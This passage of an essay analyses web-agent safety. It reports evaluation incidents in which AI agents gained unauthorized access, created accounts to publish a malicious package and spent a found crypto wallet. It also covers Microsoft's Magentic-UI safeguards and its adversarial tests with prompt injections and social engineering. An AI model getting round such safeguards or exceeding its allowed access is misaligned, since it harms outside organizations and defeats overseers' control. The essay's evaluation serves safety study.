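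Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes similar mix-ups and, unlike Fourney and colleagues, reports how often they occurred. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic's prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

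Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable, to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. By that standard, Microsoft's note about the Postmill forum was accurate but incomplete, because it explained what the site was but didn't tell the agents to stay on it.

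A missing account no longer reliably stops an agent, which is the biggest difference from 2024. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The model tried and failed to get money for a number, then found an email provider that didn't ask for one. It registered and published the package, and 15 real systems ran it. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol also attempted account recovery and opened accounts with outside services. Least privilege therefore has to mean blocking access, because an agent may be able to get access that its developers didn't give it.

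Models have also sometimes restrained themselves, as Magentic-One's agents did with captchas, but not reliably. Anthropic's newest model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, while the older Opus 4.7 continued. Forlini describes an OpenAI model that questioned whether it could use a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, then decided the money was "effectively abandoned" and spent it.

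The closest parallel to Magentic-One's ordinary tasks is the breach of an Australian government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

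People disagree about how far this counts as hacking. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived code from the portal directed visitors to an entry point that required no login. If so, the agent may partly have used access that the site had left open. But OpenAI told the government by email that the model made the server carry out instructions and created a small test file on it, which goes well beyond reading a public page.

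Microsoft's observers could step in during a run, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. People cannot watch that many runs, so the companies are automating the monitoring. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks an attempted escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

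Australia's government wants to make some of this compulsory. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that could penalize AI companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

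## How Magentic-UI keeps a person in control, and how that was tested

Magentic-UI pauses for approval before irreversible steps, as Fourney and colleagues had advised, and lets the user edit the plan beforehand and take over the browser midway. Mozannar and colleagues tested it with 12 users and in 24 adversarial scenarios (staged attacks and risky requests). None of the scenarios caused harm. But in 18 of them the system stopped to ask for approval, and the user study suggests that people don't always check carefully.

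### Booking a shuttle

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the controls with an employee who needs a seat on the next day's shuttle to work. The employee types the request, and the Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear. The Orchestrator then writes a plan that lists the steps in ordinary language and names an agent for each. The employee can reword, add, delete or reorder the steps, or type a comment and get a new version. In the example, the employee supplies the correct booking link and the pick-up spot. No agent starts on the steps until the employee accepts the plan. The researchers call this stage co-planning.

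Co-planning can help even when the request is clear. Someone who asks for a Surface laptop charger may know that only Microsoft's website officially sells it, while a reasonable first plan would be to look on Amazon.

Once the employee accepts the plan, the Orchestrator works through it one step at a time, and the interface shows each action next to a live view of the browser. The employee and the agents can pass control back and forth, which the researchers call co-tasking. If the employee wants a different seat, they can pause the agents by clicking on the browser view, pick the seat, and then let the agents continue. The agents also interrupt to ask the employee to enter the payment details and to approve the booking before they make it.

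At the end, the employee reviews the agents' actions to confirm they booked the right shuttle. Because the trip is a regular one, the employee saves the procedure as a plan for next time. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* (2025), retrieving a saved plan can be about three times as fast as generating a new one. Throughout the task, the employee has a second session open in which Magentic-UI summarizes new research papers.

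### What changed from Magentic-One

Magentic-UI's team is much like Magentic-One's, except that Coder now runs its own code and the user is a member. The Orchestrator can assign a step to the user as it would to WebSurfer. It decides who gets each step by reading a description of each member. The user's description mentions clarifying the task, solving captchas and helping when the agents are stuck, but it also includes an instruction to do its best with the other agents first. The agents can therefore tell the user that a password doesn't work, which Magentic-One's agents could not do, but they may try several other things first.

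The plan also matters more than it did in Magentic-One, where it was only a hint and the Orchestrator revised it alone. Magentic-UI's Orchestrator keeps track of which step it has reached. In each round it records in the progress ledger whether that step is complete, whether the plan needs replacing and which agent should do what next. If the plan needs replacing, for instance because a website is down, the Orchestrator writes a new one and waits for the user to accept it.

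After the user accepts a plan, the agents still have a lot of freedom. The median plan had only two steps on three of the four benchmarks the researchers used, so a single step can cover many clicks. WebSurfer can also change its approach after an error without going back to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often found that agents did more in a step than its description covered. The user therefore needs a check on individual actions as well as on the plan.

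### The action guard

The action guard checks each action before an agent carries it out. Magentic-UI's developers gave every type of action one of three labels, and the label determines what happens next:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file: the user has to approve or reject the action.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button: a language model decides whether to ask the user.
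- Never irreversible, such as scrolling: the action goes ahead.

Clicks need a judge because one click might open a menu and another might buy a plane ticket. The judge reads the proposed action and the task history, then answers yes or no to whether the action needs approval. Its instructions tell it to require approval if the action could affect safety, security, privacy or other people, or would be hard to undo, and to ask the user when unsure. Examples in the instructions of actions that need approval include submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase. An ordinary search query does not need approval. Users can also set the guard to ask about every action.

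These rules cover the emails that Magentic-One's agents tried to send, and they should also catch the repeated logins, because each attempt submits a form. They are less certain to catch an agent accepting a website's terms, because that takes only a click and it isn't in the judge's instructions.

The judge can also be wrong, and none of the four evaluations measures how often. It reads the history of the task, so a prompt injection that has misled an agent might influence the judge too.

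### Limits on what the agents can reach

Other safeguards limit the damage if a bad action gets through. Users can list the websites the agents may visit without asking. For any other site, Magentic-UI shows the user the address, page title and reason for the visit, and asks for approval. Magentic-One's agents would have needed that approval to visit the real Reddit.

The browser and the code run in containers, so the agents can reach only the files that the user shares with them. The browser is separate from the user's own and starts without saved logins, so an agent fooled by a malicious page can't misuse an email account unless its browser is logged in to it.

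The separate browser gives less protection once a user logs in to a website through it, which they can do during co-tasking. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that a Google login left over from an earlier task could let the agents give a malicious site access to the account. They advise users to avoid logging in through the agents' browser. This is sensible, but following the advice rules out many of the tasks people would most like to delegate.

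Magentic-UI also poses a privacy risk, because it sends screenshots to whichever company provides the model. The screenshots include anything the user types into a website. In the shuttle example, that could be their payment details.

### The study of 12 users

Each participant spent an hour with Magentic-UI. None had used it before, though half had used a computer-use agent in the previous month. After a demonstration, they ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna appetizers from a recipe site into a spreadsheet, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

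The participants gave Magentic-UI an average of 74.58 on the System Usability Scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and has a typical score of about 68. Nine of the 12 found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently. The main complaint was delay, which eight participants raised. Many liked co-planning because it let them add their own preferences, although three complained that Magentic-UI had not adopted their changes to the plan.

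Participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to undo. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting.

But two participants preferred being asked for approval more often than was strictly necessary, and five wanted more clarifying questions, such as one about their budget before a restaurant search. The complaints were mostly about pointless interruptions.

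Participants also differed in how carefully they checked the results. One went through the code and all the screenshots, while another glanced at the results as they appeared. Three accepted results even though they weren't sure that Magentic-UI had gone about the task correctly. One of the three noticed that it wasn't using the aquarium's official website for the prices, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

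The same participant felt confident leaving several tasks to run in the background because "a lot of safeguards have been implemented". This is worrying because the safeguards seem to have encouraged this user to trust the system as a whole. The action guard and the containers are meant to prevent harmful actions, and they do nothing to ensure that a ticket price is correct.

The study was too small and too short to measure approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they start approving them without reading. It found annoyance that could lead to this habit, but not the habit itself. Participants also lost nothing if an aquarium price was wrong, and people may check more carefully when their own money is involved.

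### The 24 adversarial scenarios

Mozannar and colleagues then tested Magentic-UI, with its default settings, on 24 scenarios that Microsoft's researchers had written themselves.

| Type of scenario | Number | What Magentic-UI did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for risky actions, such as reading a private file | 4 | Asked permission in 3, and the file was out of reach anyway; complied in 1, but the container held no secrets |
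| Social engineering, such as a fake browser update | 7 | Proposed a new plan and waited for approval in 6; left the site in 1 |
| Prompt injections in files and web pages | 12 | Proposed a new plan and waited for approval in 9; ignored the injection in 3 |
| An instruction to open its own interface and approve its own plans | 1 | Could not open the interface because the system blocks that address |

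When the researchers switched off the safeguards in a development version, some prompt injections succeeded, which shows that the model did not reliably resist such attacks without them.

Still, 24 scenarios without a failure are limited evidence. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, a true attack success rate of 12% would produce no successes in 24 attempts about 5% of the time (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out rates much below that. The sample also wasn't random, since the scenarios came from the organization that built the defenses. An outside attacker could study the system and keep adjusting an attack until it worked.

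The results also don't show what a user would have done. In the three direct requests that led to a question, the container stopped the agent even after approval. In 15 other scenarios, the run paused with a new plan on the screen. Sometimes the agent had clearly recognized the danger, as with the fake browser update. For most of the prompt injections, however, the published outcome is only that the agent made a new plan and asked for approval, so it isn't clear whether the plan included the injected instructions. If it did, a user who accepted the plan without reading it would have let the attack continue, and only the container or the lack of a saved login could have stopped it.

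### How far the layers back one another up

Mozannar and colleagues argue that safety should come from several layers, so that no single one has to be perfect. The agent may refuse a harmful step. If it doesn't, the user can reject the step, and if the user approves it by mistake, the container may still block it. The requests for private files followed this pattern.

The argument is convincing for attacks on the user's computer but weaker for actions on websites, such as booking the wrong shuttle, which a container can't stop. On a site the user has already allowed, the only remaining safeguards are the judge and the user. If the judge refers the action to the user, preventing a mistake depends on whether the user reads the request.

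The researchers tell users to review proposed actions "meticulously", which is hard to reconcile with how the participants wanted to use the system. Five said they would want to run several tasks at once, and one of them said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

Mozannar and colleagues consider adapting approval requests to each user, who may want fewer as trust develops. This would reduce the annoyance, but the aquarium example shows that a user's trust can have little to do with whether the system is right. It would be safer to start by dropping requests for actions that are easy to undo, such as adding an item to a cart. Users would then see fewer requests, and a larger share of them would be worth reading.

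### MagenticLite

In May 2026 Microsoft released a successor, MagenticLite, built for small models that can run on a user's own hardware. MagenticBrain, a 14-billion-parameter model, replaces the Orchestrator, writes code, and hands browser tasks to one of the Fara1.5 models. When both models run locally, screenshots no longer have to go to an outside company. For people who prefer larger models, Microsoft still offers the older Magentic-UI as a separate version on its *MagenticLite* GitHub page.

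Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* (2026) lists the controls that the new system keeps. Users can still see the agents' reasoning and actions, take over the browser and approve critical steps. They can also still restrict the agents to a list of websites. The browser and the code now run in Quicksand, a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. This usually isolates programs more strongly than a container does. (The model card, Microsoft's *Fara1.5 4B*, still describes a Docker container.)

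Planning has changed more. MagenticLite plans step by step as it goes, and Microsoft Research doesn't mention the editable plan among the features it kept. Of Magentic-UI's 24 scenarios, 15 ended with a request to approve a new plan. If users no longer approve a whole plan before work starts, or a new one when the old one fails, they lose a safeguard, and those results may not carry over to MagenticLite.

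Approvals also work differently. In the browser, Fara1.5 itself has to recognize a "critical point" and stop. According to the model card, this is a point where the user hasn't provided necessary personal information, the task is ambiguous, or the next action is irreversible and the user hasn't authorized it.

The earlier Fara-7B never went past such a point, but Fara1.5 continues once it has permission, which the user can give in the original request. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks to register for a workshop and adds "Submit when complete." The model then fills in the form and submits it without pausing.

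This addresses the complaint about needless approvals, but it has drawbacks. An employee who tells MagenticLite to book a shuttle and submit the form has approved the booking before seeing which seat the agent chose. The same model now reads the web pages and decides whether to stop for approval, whereas Magentic-UI used fixed labels and a separate judge. A prompt injection that takes control of the model might therefore also prevent it from asking for approval.

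A demonstration by Behl, Shi and Mozannar in *MagenticLite* also shows that a browser that starts without logins can gain one within a single task. Shi asks MagenticLite to update some conference notes and then email them to a colleague. The agent asks for help with the login, Shi takes over the browser to log in, and the agent goes on to write the email. After that, the virtual machine still protects Shi's computer, but the agent has access to the email account.

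Microsoft's safety results for the new Fara1.5 models are favorable, but the evidence is limited. The models refused all 111 tasks in a set of harmful requests, but Awadallah and colleagues had trained them on reworded variants of those tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar ones. The researchers also report that the models stop at critical points about as often as Fara-7B and remain "robust" to prompt injections, but they give no figures for either claim. The model card still lists prompt injection as a known risk.

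Microsoft's model card *MagenticBrain* (2026) describes the model's safety behavior as "comparable to or better than" that of Qwen3-14B, the model it started from, on tests that included jailbreaks and prompt injections. Like the similar claim about Magentic-One, this is only a comparison. Microsoft points out that MagenticBrain depends on the surrounding software to run its commands and ask for confirmation. The system's safety therefore depends heavily on that software, but the announcement and the model cards report safety tests only for the models. They report no tests of the complete application comparable to the 24 scenarios.
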